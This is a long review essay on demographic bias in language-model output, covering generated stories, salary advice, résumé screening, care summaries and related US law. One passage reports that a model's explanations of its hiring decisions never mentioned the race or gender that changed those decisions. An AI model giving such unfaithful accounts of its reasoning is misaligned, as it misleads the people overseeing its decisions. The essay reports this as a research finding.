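Jiang, Keleg and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning*, used the decoder that Park recommends, proportional sampling with a temperature of 1 and no tokens removed. They gave four small open models 100 differently worded prompts for each of 39 British and American occupations, and counted the men and women in the answers. On average, the share of each gender was 13 to 33 percentage points away from national statistics, depending on the model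 and country, and 25 to 36 points away from an even split.

Larger commercial models are often more one-sided. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked four of them for profiles of workers in 41 American occupations, usually 10,000 per occupation, at the default temperature. In the median occupation, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium gave every worker the same gender, GPT-4 gave 99 per cent of workers the same gender, and Gemini 2.5 gave 89 per cent. If a model assigned women a probability of 70 per cent, sampling would practically never produce a thousand women in a row. So if the default settings use sampling, as is usual, the probabilities themselves must have been close to 100 per cent.

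Van der Linden and colleagues also found that, across the four models combined, occupations dominated by one gender became more lopsided. But in 27 of the 164 combinations of model and occupation, the majority switched, usually from men to women. Women are 23 per cent of American chefs, yet all four models made most of their chefs women. Gemini made 85 per cent of its software developers women, when the real figure is 20 per cent. The decoders in the table can enlarge a majority but cannot reverse it.

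The errors for race were larger. White workers were under-represented by 31 percentage points on average and Black workers by 9, which was enough to remove Black workers almost entirely from many occupations. In Gemini's output, 99.9 per cent of housekeepers were Hispanic.

Other research finds a stronger tilt towards women. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) examined stories by ten models about 106 occupations. In the median occupation, men made up less than 20 per cent of the characters, compared with 47 per cent of real workers. For 35 occupations, at least 80 per cent of the stories were about women, while only five had as large a share about men. The size and even the direction of the average error therefore depend on the models and the prompts. None of this research found that models reproduce real proportions without intervention.

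### How training changes the probabilities before the decoder acts

Preference training can move a model away from the proportions in its text. As *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) points out, if the reward for pleasing people were all that counted, it would be optimal to put all the probability on the best-scoring answer. Developers therefore penalise the model for moving too far from where it started. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the ideal result for a choice between two answers:

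π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p(y)^(1/β)

Here π_ref(y) is the probability of answer y before preference training, p(y) is the share of people who prefer that answer, and β is the strength of the penalty. The sign ∝ means the two results must still be rescaled to add up to 1. In practice the power 1/β can be 10 or even 100, so small preferences have large effects.

In the nurse example, "she" has a probability of 70 per cent after pretraining. If 55 per cent of the judges slightly prefer the sentence with "she", a power of 10 raises the probability of "she" to about 95 per cent. If 55 per cent prefer "he" instead, the probability of "she" falls to about 24 per cent. A narrow majority of judges can make a stereotype nearly universal or reverse it, which may be how women came to be most of the chefs. Proportional sampling could not recover the original figure, because it would reproduce the new one.

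Real training can change the probabilities more than the formula predicts. Jiang and colleagues used direct preference optimisation, a common method of preference training, on pairs of answers in which men and women were preferred equally often. According to the formula, training on such pairs should not change the probabilities, but in all four models every occupation became either entirely male or entirely female.

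Training does not always narrow a model's output, though. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) found that preference and instruction training greatly reduced the number of plausible ways to continue a text, and noted that this helps when a question has only one right answer. By contrast, Gadhia and colleagues found that OLMo 3's word choices became less predictable after each stage of later training, and that its stories became more varied. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites evidence that preference-trained models keep more variety than others when only good answers are counted.

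The shift in proportions matters more to Park's argument than the loss of variety. As OLMo 3's stories grew more varied, the share of women among the workers in them kept rising, even though its instruction-tuning data linked most mentions of the occupations with men. The proportions in a finished chatbot's output may therefore match neither the web text nor anything its developer chose.

Developers can correct them, but prompting the model to do so works badly. When Jiang and colleagues wrote the desired proportions into the prompt, the average error rose in all four models. This is unsurprising, since a model writes each answer without access to the other 99. Further training did work. In their method, the model first draws a hidden marker for "male" or "female" with the desired probability, then writes an answer to match. This brought the gender shares to within 5 to 10 percentage points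 of an even split. Ordinary fine-tuning on balanced examples did about as well for that target, but was usually worse at matching real statistics.

### What one reader sees

Most readers would see no sign of the proportions even if sampling were perfectly proportional. Someone who asks for one story about a nurse gets a woman or a man, and cannot tell from it that 30 per cent of nurses are men. Someone who asks for ten separate stories has a 0.7^10 chance, or about 3 per cent, of getting only women. A decoder that always takes the most likely token would make this certain. Park's remedy therefore helps a publisher who generates a series of careers leaflets much more than a child who asks one question.

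Random choice is the wrong remedy when the sentence is about a real person. If John's brother is a nurse, proportional sampling would produce "she" for him in 70 per cent of translations. If the text doesn't indicate a person's gender, the program should avoid assigning one.

### Which proportions a model should aim for

Whether a model writes about too many women or too few depends on the reference chosen for comparison, as Zheng, He and colleagues show in *Who Should Be Generated?* (2026). They asked six leading models to create a chief executive in the United States, 30 times each, and between 77 and 100 per cent of the characters were women. Women are 33.0 per cent of American chief executives and 49.8 per cent of residents. An invented executive has no true gender, so no single answer is an error, and we cannot determine from the answers alone which figure to compare them with.

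Anyone who aims for current shares assumes that a story about a job should reflect who holds that job. That assumption makes sense for simulating a labour market or reconstructing a historical workplace. Zheng and colleagues argue that the assumption needs a separate defence elsewhere, because today's shares partly result from discrimination and barriers to entry, and because a character of any gender can portray a job accurately. Park's phrase about representing "the population" does not settle the matter, because he does not say whether he means the people who do a job, the people who live in a country or the people who write online.

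Zheng and colleagues prefer the resident population as the benchmark for ordinary fiction set in a named country. They assume that every resident has an equal claim to appear in any role, so about half of the nurses and half of the carpenters would be women. They acknowledge that this is an assumption and that other uses may call for a different one.

Using equal shares instead assumes that each category deserves the same space, however small it is. This hardly differs from using the resident population for gender, but it differs a great deal for race. Jiang and colleagues' even target has five racial categories, so Native Hawaiians and other Pacific Islanders, a very small part of the American population, would make up a fifth of the workers in every occupation. When Zheng and colleagues replaced resident shares with equal ones across gender, race, religion and sexual orientation, the models'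 scores changed by an average of about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the texts were the same.

A model could also leave out the group marker, for instance by writing "they". This assumes that the reader doesn't need to know the person's gender, which is often true of a job description and less often of a novel. Readers may still picture a woman when they read "nurse". Models seldom use "they" without being asked. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) tested 22 models and found that they underused "they" for both typically male and typically female occupations.

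The right target therefore depends on the use. A careers publisher has good reason to want an even split, because the leaflets are about who could do the job. An economist who generates an artificial workforce needs it to match the current shares. A law that imposed one target on all generated text would make the text unsuitable for one of these uses. This is a better reason for lawmakers to hold back than the argument about the decoder, but it applies only to text about invented people.

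Park's proposal gives developers no reason to wait. Their training already changes the proportions in their models' output, so leaving the result alone is also a decision. The long-term review would also need something to examine, and Park does not say what finding should end it. Developers could start by publishing the proportions their models produce for common occupations, along with their target and their reasons for choosing it.

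## Chatbots that know the user's name: whether stereotyped answers harm people

Park's argument was about text on invented people, but chatbots also write to real people and often have information about them. ChatGPT's memory feature can store a user's name and use it in later conversations. In 2024 ChatGPT had access to the name in about 15 per cent of a user's chats. A name usually suggests a sex and sometimes an ethnic group, so Mary and John might get different answers to the same question. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024) measured how often this happened. The researchers worked for OpenAI, which let them use real conversations.

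### How OpenAI tested for stereotypes

The researchers sorted 1.1 million English prompts into 66 tasks, such as writing a cover letter or recommending a restaurant. ChatGPT subscribers had sent the prompts in late 2023 and early January 2024. Six OpenAI models then answered prompts as if they came from users with names typical of women or men, or of Asian, Black, Hispanic or White Americans. The researchers used only the first message of each conversation, because a different answer might have led the user to write a different second message.

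Another model, GPT-4o, judged the answers. It received a prompt and two answers, one written for a user with a woman's name and one for a user with a man's, but the names were hidden. It had to decide whether giving the first answer to a woman and the second to a man would be a harmful stereotype, whether the reverse would be, or neither. In an earlier version of the test, the researchers told GPT-4o who had received which answer. It then rated almost any difference as harmful, and often did so again after they swapped the labels.

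Some stereotyped pairs arise by chance. One user asked for projects for "ECE", which can refer to a field of education or a field of engineering. Suppose the model chooses education half the time, whatever the name. In a quarter of pairs the woman gets education and the man engineering, which looks like a stereotype, and in another quarter it is the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

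net rate = stereotyped pairs − reversed pairs

In this example the result is 25 − 25 = 0 per cent, as it should be, because the name made no difference.

In a random sample of chats, the net rate for gender was below 0.1 per cent of pairs in every model. Rates were highest for stories, where GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest model, exceeded 2 per cent. The newer models stayed below 1 per cent on every task. The researchers found no significant difference by gender or race in the quality of the answers, such as their accuracy or clarity.

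Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used for preference training, cut the rate of stereotyped answers by a factor of roughly 3 to 12 on the tasks the researchers compared. Before this training, when the prompt was "What is 44:4", a user named Melissa got an answer from GPT-4o mini about a ratio of adults to infants, while a user named Anthony got one about chromosomes and genetic algorithms. After it, both got the answer that 44 divided by 4 is 11. So although preference training can distort the share of women in stories, it can also reduce bias.

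Rates were also about twice as high when the name came from ChatGPT's memory as when it came from "custom instructions", a profile that users write themselves. OpenAI's software adds an instruction to ignore that profile unless the request is directly related to it. This instruction may partly explain the lower rates. If so, adding a sentence to the system prompt is an easy way to mitigate bias.

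To check the judge's reliability, the researchers asked a varied group of people to rate a small sample of pairs from public conversations. For gender, the judge's scores correlated strongly with the average human rating (0.86). The correlation was 0.75 for comparisons of Asian and White names, 0.67 for Black and White names, and only 0.34 for Hispanic and White names. The low rates for gender are therefore fairly credible, but the rates for Hispanic users are much less credible.

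### What swapping names can miss

These figures are out of date, since OpenAI has replaced all six models. A name-swap test of a new model would still not detect unfairness that depends on how people write or what they ask about, because the prompt stays the same. Eloundou and colleagues cite research by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, who found that GPT-4 gave less accurate answers to users with weaker English.

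Comparing answers in pairs can also miss a pattern across answers that each look reasonable. The researchers looked for such patterns separately, and GPT-4o picked the answer to the user with a woman's name as the one in simpler language in 52.1 per cent of pairs. But its judgements of simplicity agreed poorly with people's (a correlation of 0.48), so readers might not notice the difference.

### Advice about pay

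Advice about pay is easier to compare because it comes in dollars. Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026), in *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, sent 80,000 prompts to four models about candidates preparing to negotiate a job offer. The candidates differed only in their first names and pronouns. All four models suggested a higher salary for the men. The average gap was $1,594 for Llama 3.3 70B and $15,915 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, with GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash in between.

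The models also ranked 25 things a candidate might negotiate. In the table, an odds ratio above 1 means the models tended to rank the item higher for women than for men, and a ratio below 1 means the reverse.

| Item | Odds ratio |
|---|---|
| Remote or hybrid work | 2.32 |
| Parental leave | 2.26 |
| Flexible hours | 1.61 |
| Salary increases | 0.75 |
| Relocation assistance | 0.63 |
| Stock options or equity | 0.61 |

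Only one of the 25 items, wellness programmes, showed no significant difference. Born and colleagues also asked 500 American adults which items they associated with the traditional roles of breadwinner and caregiver. The more people associated an item with caregiving, the more the models favoured it for women (a correlation of about 0.7).

A fixed list of 25 items could exaggerate such differences by making a model rank things it might never have mentioned. But the pattern also appeared in an earlier experiment with 6,000 open-ended requests for advice, in which the candidates stated their gender. Men were advised to ask for $2,408 more on average, and 80 per cent of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women.

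*Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* (Geiger, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2024) found smaller and less consistent gaps. The researchers sent each of four versions of ChatGPT 98,800 prompts about the salary of a graduate joining Google. When the graduate asked for advice, GPT-4o's suggested salary was on average $809 higher for "he" than for "she". When the employer asked, it was $551 lower for "he", but this difference did not pass the researchers' strict test of significance. Both gaps were much smaller than the effect of who was asking in GPT-4 Turbo, whose average figure was $22,907 higher when the graduate asked than when the employer did.

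The larger gaps in 2026 show that OpenAI's low rates from 2024 are no reason to think the problem has gone away. They are not evidence that chatbots are getting worse, because the two studies used different jobs and different models. OpenAI's 66 tasks included career advice, and no model except GPT-3.5 Turbo had a rate above 1 per cent on any of them. But a lower salary target is not obviously a stereotype to a judge comparing one pair of answers, and the pattern appears only when many answers are averaged.

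Memory could make the gaps larger. Sorokovikova, Chizhov and colleagues (2025), in *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, asked four models what salary a person should request for a junior or senior job in Denver, in five fields. They repeated each question 30 times and compared groups by sex, ethnicity and type of migrant. The advice differed significantly in 111 of 400 comparisons, while chance alone would produce about 20. They then built one persona from the groups with the highest figures and another from those with the lowest. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 comparisons. This pairing was designed as a worst case. Few people would describe themselves so fully in one question, but a chatbot with a memory can collect the same details over months.

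The kind of test also matters, because a developer who looked only at exam scores would have found almost no bias. Sorokovikova and colleagues also told the models to take on these identities and answer exam questions. Only 5 of 720 comparisons showed a significant difference, even before they corrected for the number of tests.

### Résumés that make women younger

A chatbot can also build assumptions about a user into a document. Guilbeault and colleagues had GPT-4o mini write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations, using 16 women's names and 16 men's. They gave the model a name and an occupation, and asked for a date of birth, education, years of experience and skills. On average, the women in the résumés were 1.6 years younger than the men and had 0.9 fewer years of relevant experience.

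This probably does little harm to someone who asks for help with her own résumé, because she has to replace the invented dates with real ones. It matters more if someone uses the résumés as examples, for instance in a careers course. The researchers also had the model score the résumés. It gave older applicants higher scores, and age raised men's scores more than women's, although young women scored higher than young men. The next section covers whether models rank real applicants unfairly.

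### Offence, belief and conduct

So far we know only that the answers differ. A stereotyped answer might offend readers, change their beliefs, or change their behavior. Each effect needs separate evidence, because a person can be offended by a stereotype without believing it, or follow bad advice without noticing anything offensive.

In *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024) looked for all three effects, using errors in image search rather than chatbot text. They first asked 80 people which of 80 everyday objects were stereotypically linked with women or men. Only 13 objects, such as handbags and neckties, seemed stereotyped to more than half of them. Nobody saw a stereotype in keyboards, although researchers had previously treated the link between keyboards and men as one.

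To measure offence, researchers asked 300 people how upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed various errors made them feel, on a scale from 0 to 9. Errors that fitted a stereotype, such as a program wrongly detecting a skirt on a woman, bothered people more than neutral errors did, but the average difference was modest, at 0.67 points among women and 0.33 among men.

Men objected more to some errors that went against stereotypes, especially when the program detected lipstick or other feminine items on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that these objections may reflect anxiety about masculinity or hostility towards transgender people, and that developers should give them less weight if so. They may be right, but they did not measure either motive. If developers should discount some people's offence, they cannot decide what to correct from the amount of offence alone. They also need a reason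 to think that the error wrongs someone, such as the argument from dignity in the section on word vectors.

Wang and colleagues tested whether errors in image search results change people's beliefs and conduct. They showed each of 600 people one page of results. Some saw photographs of women wrongly matched to a search for a stereotyped object, such as an oven. Others saw photographs of men wrongly matched to the same search, or photographs of women wrongly matched to a search for a neutral object, such as a bowl. Afterwards the groups did not differ significantly in their beliefs about women, their attitudes towards them, or the way they tagged pictures. Tagging was a sensible measure of conduct, because online workers like these often label the data on which developers train models. But the participants saw only one page of results, after a lifetime of exposure to stereotypes about women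 and kitchens, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effects of years of exposure.

Guilbeault and colleagues did find a change in belief. They asked 459 Americans to estimate the average age of people in various occupations. One group first searched Google for a picture of someone in the occupation, while the other searched for unrelated things, such as apples. People who picked a picture of a woman guessed 5.5 years younger than those who picked a man. That figure overstates the effect of the pictures, since participants may have chosen ones that matched what they already had in mind. The group that searched for unrelated things provides a better comparison. They guessed about 2 years younger for occupations they thought of as female, and searching for pictures of people in the occupations widened the gap by about 0.8 years.

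The two results are compatible. Most people have already heard that women belong in the kitchen, and one more example is unlikely to change their minds, but few have a firm view on the average age of a bookkeeper. Wang and colleagues make a similar point about earlier research, which found that beliefs changed when the occupations were obscure, such as lapidary. If this is right, a chatbot's answer has the most influence when the reader doesn't know what to think. People ask for salary advice because they don't know what to ask for, so biased salary advice may be more dangerous than a stereotyped story.

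None of these experiments measured whether a woman who gets a lower figure from a chatbot then asks for less. Born and colleagues point to decades of research showing that people's expectations before a negotiation affect how they bargain and what they get. Some users therefore probably act on the advice, but we don't know how many or how much they lose.

### A small effect and a billion users

Eloundou and colleagues warn that biases too subtle for any one user to notice could reinforce stereotypes in aggregate. If a billion people each asked a chatbot one question a day, the chatbot knew the user's name in 15 per cent of cases, and the name led to a harmful stereotype in one in a thousand of those, the chatbot would give 150,000 stereotyped answers a day.

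The argument is weaker than it seems because it multiplies answers rather than harms. If most readers forget a stereotyped story at once, 150,000 such stories may do little damage. The multiplication is more informative for pay. The smallest gap that Born and colleagues found was $1,594. If a tenth of that gap carried over into women's pay, a million women who followed the advice would together lose about $159 million a year. This estimate is weak because the tenth is a guess.

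Someone can accept that the total is large and still oppose legal compulsion. A person who gets one stereotyped story a year loses very little, and a law against such stories would have to define a harmful stereotype. Wang and colleagues' participants disagreed about that even for household objects, and the assessments of OpenAI's judge often differed from people's for Hispanic names. A regulator would have to settle these disputes for every chatbot at once, and a mistaken correction would also reach a billion users. For stories, this objection seems to me stronger than the argument from scale.

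This argument is much less convincing for salary advice, where the effect is common and consistent. It shifts the average, and it went against women in all four models that Born and colleagues tested. A name-swap test measures the gap in dollars, so nobody has to define a stereotype first. The gap was also ten times as large in one model as in another, which suggests that developers could reduce it. They have good reason to do so now, even without proof that users lose money. But lawmakers should want better evidence of what users do with the advice before they impose a legal duty.

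### When the user wants a personal answer

A woman who tells a chatbot that she has a baby and wants to work from home should get different advice from a man who wants to move abroad. Bias mitigation that gave them the same advice would make the chatbot less useful without protecting anyone. The right response is harder to determine when a user has said nothing about her wishes and the chatbot has only her name to go on.

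Guessing users' preferences from their names has some merit. If women on average care more about flexible hours, putting flexible hours higher on a woman's list will suit more women than it annoys. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge this case for personalisation but note that a name is an unreliable guide to a person's sex or ethnicity. They found that a model might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone with an Asian-sounding name, which some users would welcome and others would reasonably resent.

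Born and colleagues reply that applying a group average to someone who has revealed no preferences is statistical discrimination, even if the average is accurate. They add that the preferences may result from unequal working conditions, and cite research in which men's and women's preferences differed less once people saw what family-friendly terms would cost them in long-term pay.

A chatbot doesn't need to guess from a user's name whether they care more about pay or flexibility. It can ask, which takes a few seconds and also works for men who want parental leave. This is a better objection to stereotyped advice than the charge of discrimination, which is inconclusive. An employer who relies on averages does so for its own benefit, whereas an adviser is supposed to serve the client, and human advisers often have to guess.

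Preferences also do little to justify the salary gap, since few people would choose to earn less for the same job. A more serious defence is that a lower figure might be prudent. Geiger and colleagues note that women often negotiate less aggressively because they face discrimination when they push harder. But if that is why the figure is lower, the user needs to be told, so that she can decide whether to take the risk. She is unlikely to discover that her figure is lower, because she never sees the one a man would have got.

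When a chatbot remembers details about a user, it is harder to tell whether its answers reflect her wishes or assumptions about her group. It may have stored that she is called Emily, has two children and wants a promotion. A developer can still separate these influences by changing only "Emily" to "Greg" in the stored profile. If the chatbot then recommends a higher salary, the difference cannot be due to anything she said she wanted.

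## Language models that screen job applicants

An employer that receives hundreds of applications for one job can have a language model decide which of them a recruiter reads. If the model is biased, someone may lose an interview. A chatbot user can ignore a poor answer or ask again, but a rejected applicant never sees the model's score. The case for a duty to correct bias is therefore strongest in applicant screening. However, correcting a bias requires knowing which applicants the model favours, and experiments disagree about that.

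### How a model screens a résumé

One screening method is retrieval. An embedding model turns the job description and each résumé into vectors, and the software passes on the résumés with the highest cosine similarity to the job description, for instance the top 10 per cent. The other method is to give a chat model the job advertisement and a résumé, and ask for a score from 0 to 100 or a yes or no.

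A name-swap test works with either method. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave each of 14 chat models 24,024 pairs of applicants who differed only in name, one typically White and one typically Black. GPT-3.5 Turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. It treated the two alike in all the others, so the gap is

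(953 − 443) / 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points

If the names made no difference, the 1,396 split decisions would divide about evenly. A division this uneven would almost never happen by chance.

### Which applicants the models favour

Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested the retrieval method. They put different first names on 554 résumés, always with the surname Williams, and used three embedding models to compare the résumés with 571 job descriptions in nine occupations. For each model and occupation, they checked whether one group appeared in the top 10 per cent more often than chance would explain. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1 per cent of these tests and Black names in 8.6 per cent. Men's names had an advantage in 51.9 per cent and women's in 11.1 per cent. White men's names had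 an advantage over Black men's in every test.

These percentages are shares of tests, not of applicants, so a model that gave White names a small but consistent advantage would look as bad as one that rejected every Black applicant.

The White names were also about 5.5 times as common in web text as the Black men's names, because Wilson and Caliskan wanted to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used equally common names, the result reversed, with Black names having the advantage in 51.9 per cent of tests and White names in 22.2 per cent. The models may have been responding partly to how familiar a name was. This distinction matters less to applicants than to an engineer looking for the cause, because a model that marks down rare names would still disadvantage Black applicants if their names tend to be rarer.

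An, Huang and colleagues found a different pattern in chat models (*AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases*, VoxDev, 2025). They had five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned experience, education and skills at random, so any systematic difference between groups had to come from the names. All five models scored women higher than men, and most scored Black men lower than White men. Compared with White men, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave Black women 0.38 points more, White women 0.22 points more and Black men 0.30 points less.

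Such small differences matter near a cut-off. If an employer accepted scores of 80 and above, about 35 per cent of applicants would pass. The researchers estimate that GPT-3.5 Turbo's bias would raise a Black woman's chance of passing by 1.7 percentage points and lower a Black man's by 1.4.

A test of race alone would have missed most of this pattern. With equal numbers of men and women, Black applicants would score only 0.07 points lower on average than White applicants, because the higher scores of Black women would offset the lower scores of Black men.

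### Bias that returns with realistic detail

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that telling a model not to discriminate against job applicants works in simple tests but fails in more realistic ones. They swapped the names on real information technology résumés and tried four instructions against bias, including a short reminder about discrimination law. With a basic prompt, the gaps between groups were close to zero.

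The researchers then added the name, location and culture of a real company, taken from its public careers page. When given details about Meta, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose Black and White applicants for interview at rates that differed by 6 to 9 percentage points. In Mistral Small 24B, an open model, the gap grew from 2 points to 11. All the gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Meta states on its page that it wants people from all backgrounds, but the gap was about as large when the researchers deleted such phrases.

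The models' explanations didn't reveal the bias. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when the applicant's race or gender changed, and none of its explanations mentioned either. Removing names wouldn't solve the problem, because the models also favoured anonymous applicants with links to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those with links to Georgetown or Emory.

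Karvonen and Marks had more success when they edited the numbers inside four open models. As a model reads, it represents the text as a series of vectors. The researchers averaged these vectors over texts about White people and over texts about Black people, and used the difference to find a direction, u, that separates the two groups. They did the same for men and women. During screening, they moved every vector v to the midpoint, b, along each direction:

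v′ = v − (v · u − b) u

Suppose texts about men average 4 along the gender direction and texts about women average 2. The edit sets every vector to 3 in that direction and leaves every perpendicular direction unchanged.

The gaps usually fell below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The method lowered Mistral Small's score on a general-knowledge exam by 0.1 points and Gemma 3 12B's by 3.7. It resembles the method that Bolukbasi and colleagues used on word vectors, but Karvonen and Marks judged it by the model's decisions rather than by an association score.

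The tests covered only two racial groups and two genders, though, and the prompts generally had no detailed job description. The edit also requires access to the model's internal numbers, which employers who rent a closed model such as GPT-4o don't have.

### Why the results differ

The age of the models may be part of the explanation. Gao and colleagues found that every model released in 2024 or later either had no significant racial gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.0 percentage points. Most of these models also favoured women, Claude 3 Haiku by 5.8 points. GPT-5.4 mini, from March 2026, had no significant gap for race or gender.

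Gao and colleagues suggest that later training first overcorrected models' bias and then brought some models back toward neutrality. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) also found a slight preference for women and non-White candidates, and they suspect that developers' efforts to correct bias caused it. That explanation would also fit Wilson and Caliskan's result, since their embedding models were trained to match documents rather than to produce answers that human judges prefer.

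However, Gao and colleagues tested only one model from the older generation, GPT-3.5 Turbo. It favoured men by 1.9 points when they asked it for a yes or no, whereas An and colleagues found that it gave women higher scores. The two groups may have used different versions of the model, but they also gave it different tasks, and the task clearly affects the result.

An employer's software could invite more women to interview and still estimate lower salaries for them. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) had five older models estimate salaries from 2,484 résumés, each in male and female versions. All five gave the male versions a higher average salary, by between 1.0 and 2.8 per cent. Part of the gap came from the researchers' wording, which described men as "decisive" and women as "empathetic", for example. With identical wording, a male name, title and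 pronouns still raised the estimate in three of four models that played an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four that played a senior expert.

Bias also varies by job. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) found that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, and that the bias was worst in health care. The quality of the résumé matters too. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), one version of Gemini gave an underqualified applicant a lower score with a Black, Hispanic or White name than with no name. The order of the applicants can also have an effect. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which order effects and ties were comparable to the demographic differences that the audit was meant to measure.

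An employer therefore cannot look up the direction of its tool's bias in a published study. An employer that assumed its tool disadvantaged women and added points to their scores might make the bias worse. It would also take on the legal risk of adjusting scores by group, which the section on Colorado covers.

Keita and colleagues cite a field experiment with more than 83,000 applications, which found that distinctively Black names reduced the rate of employer contact by 2.1 percentage points. If it is justified to compensate for such discrimination elsewhere by favouring Black applicants, that needs a policy that an employer can state and defend. The tilt towards Black applicants in these models is not such a policy, because no employer chose it and it can appear or vanish when someone pastes in a careers page.

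### The four-fifths guideline

Rejected applicants can seldom run a name-swap test on an employer's software, but they may be able to obtain its results. Suppose that 100 people from each of two groups apply, and that 30 from the first group and 45 from the second pass the screening. The ratio of the pass rates is

0.30 / 0.45 = 0.67

Under the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, a ratio below 0.80 is a sign that a selection method may have a disparate impact. The first group would need 36 passes to reach 0.80.

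Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the groups. If both groups were equally likely to pass, a gap this large would arise only about 3 times in 100. But the result does not show what caused the gap. The software may have reacted to names, or fewer people in the first group may have held a licence that the job requires. A low ratio also does not prove that the employer broke the law, because the employer can still argue business necessity, and the federal government disputes the doctrine of disparate impact itself.

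The ratio does not depend on the number of applicants. If each group had only 20 applicants, and 6 passed in one group and 9 in the other, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance alone would produce a gap that large about four times in ten.

A ratio above 0.80 does not show that the software is unbiased either. If 45 per cent of White-named applicants pass and GPT-3.5 Turbo's gap of 2.12 percentage points applies, then 42.9 per cent of Black-named applicants pass and the ratio is 0.95, even though the résumés are identical and the names caused the whole difference. If only 6 per cent of White-named applicants pass, the same gap gives a ratio of 0.65. An employer therefore needs both to track pass rates, which reveals unequal results, and to swap the names on résumés, which shows whether the names caused them.

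### Whether recruiters correct the model

A recruiter who reviews the model's recommendations could in principle overrule a biased one. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested whether people do. They asked 528 people in the United States to pick three of five applicants within four minutes. Two of the qualified applicants were White, and two were Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided that person had to choose two applicants from one group and one from the other. The recommendations came from a simulated AI whose bias the researchers controlled. For well-paid jobs, the results were as follows:

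| Recommendations | Share favouring White applicants | Chance that people chose more White applicants |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards White applicants | 74% | 75% |
| Moderately biased against White applicants | 26% | 25% |
| Severely biased towards White applicants | 100% | 90% |
| Severely biased against White applicants | 0% | 9% |

When the recommendations were moderately biased, people reproduced the bias almost exactly. Even those who thought the recommendations were poor followed them in some conditions. Taking a test of unconscious bias beforehand seemed to make people about 13 per cent more likely to choose applicants who did not fit the stereotype for the job, but none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

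The experiment made it easy to follow the AI's recommendations. The four qualified applicants were about equally good, so following a recommendation never meant choosing someone worse, and participants saw too few decisions to notice a pattern. The participants were online volunteers rather than professional recruiters, although hiring experience made no detectable difference. We therefore don't know whether a recruiter would follow a biased model if it recommended a clearly weaker applicant. But many applicants for the same job are about equally good, and the model's bias could then determine who gets an interview. A reviewer who sees one decision at a time can't correct this, so someone also has to check the totals across many decisions.

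A model that only summarizes résumés can still influence recruiters. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million model-written résumé summaries and found that changing the applicant's name affected how the summaries evaluated the applicant more than which facts they included. These subtle differences made later hiring decisions less stable, and a recruiter who reads only the summary cannot detect them.

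### Summaries of care records

Social workers face a similar problem when a model summarises their notes. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took records about 617 older people from a London local authority and made a copy of each record with the person's gender changed. Four models then summarised both versions.

The summaries by Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant gender differences. Those by Google's Gemma used terms for physical health 15,065 times for men and 14,391 times for women. Of 19 uses of the word "disabled", 18 referred to men. In one pair, the man's summary listed delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's included only "subsequent health complications". These differences arose mostly because Gemma left out women's illnesses, and rarely because it invented illnesses for men.

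We can't tell which group a difference in a model's output harms without knowing what the reader will do with the text. Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, but local authorities allocate care according to need, so a more negative summary may get someone more help. A test that measured only tone would still count the difference as bias against men.

Rickman did not measure how much care anyone received, and a social worker who visits in person may notice what a summary omits. The overall difference in physical health terms was less than 5 per cent. Still, a local authority doesn't need proof of lost services before it acts, because it can choose a different model. It should test that model on its own notes first, because other research that Rickman cites found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

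### Mobley v. Workday

Employers often buy their screening software from another company, and an American lawsuit is testing whether the seller can be liable for discrimination as well as the employer. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells personnel software, in 2023. He claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him because he is Black, over 40 and disabled (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleges that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening, faces California lawsuit*, 2026).

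Discrimination law mainly covers employers, and Workday was not the employer for any of these jobs. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court for the Northern District of California still let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Under this theory, when employers delegate the rejection of applicants to a vendor's software, the vendor is responsible for how the software does it. The judge did not accept a separate theory that Workday was an employment agency.

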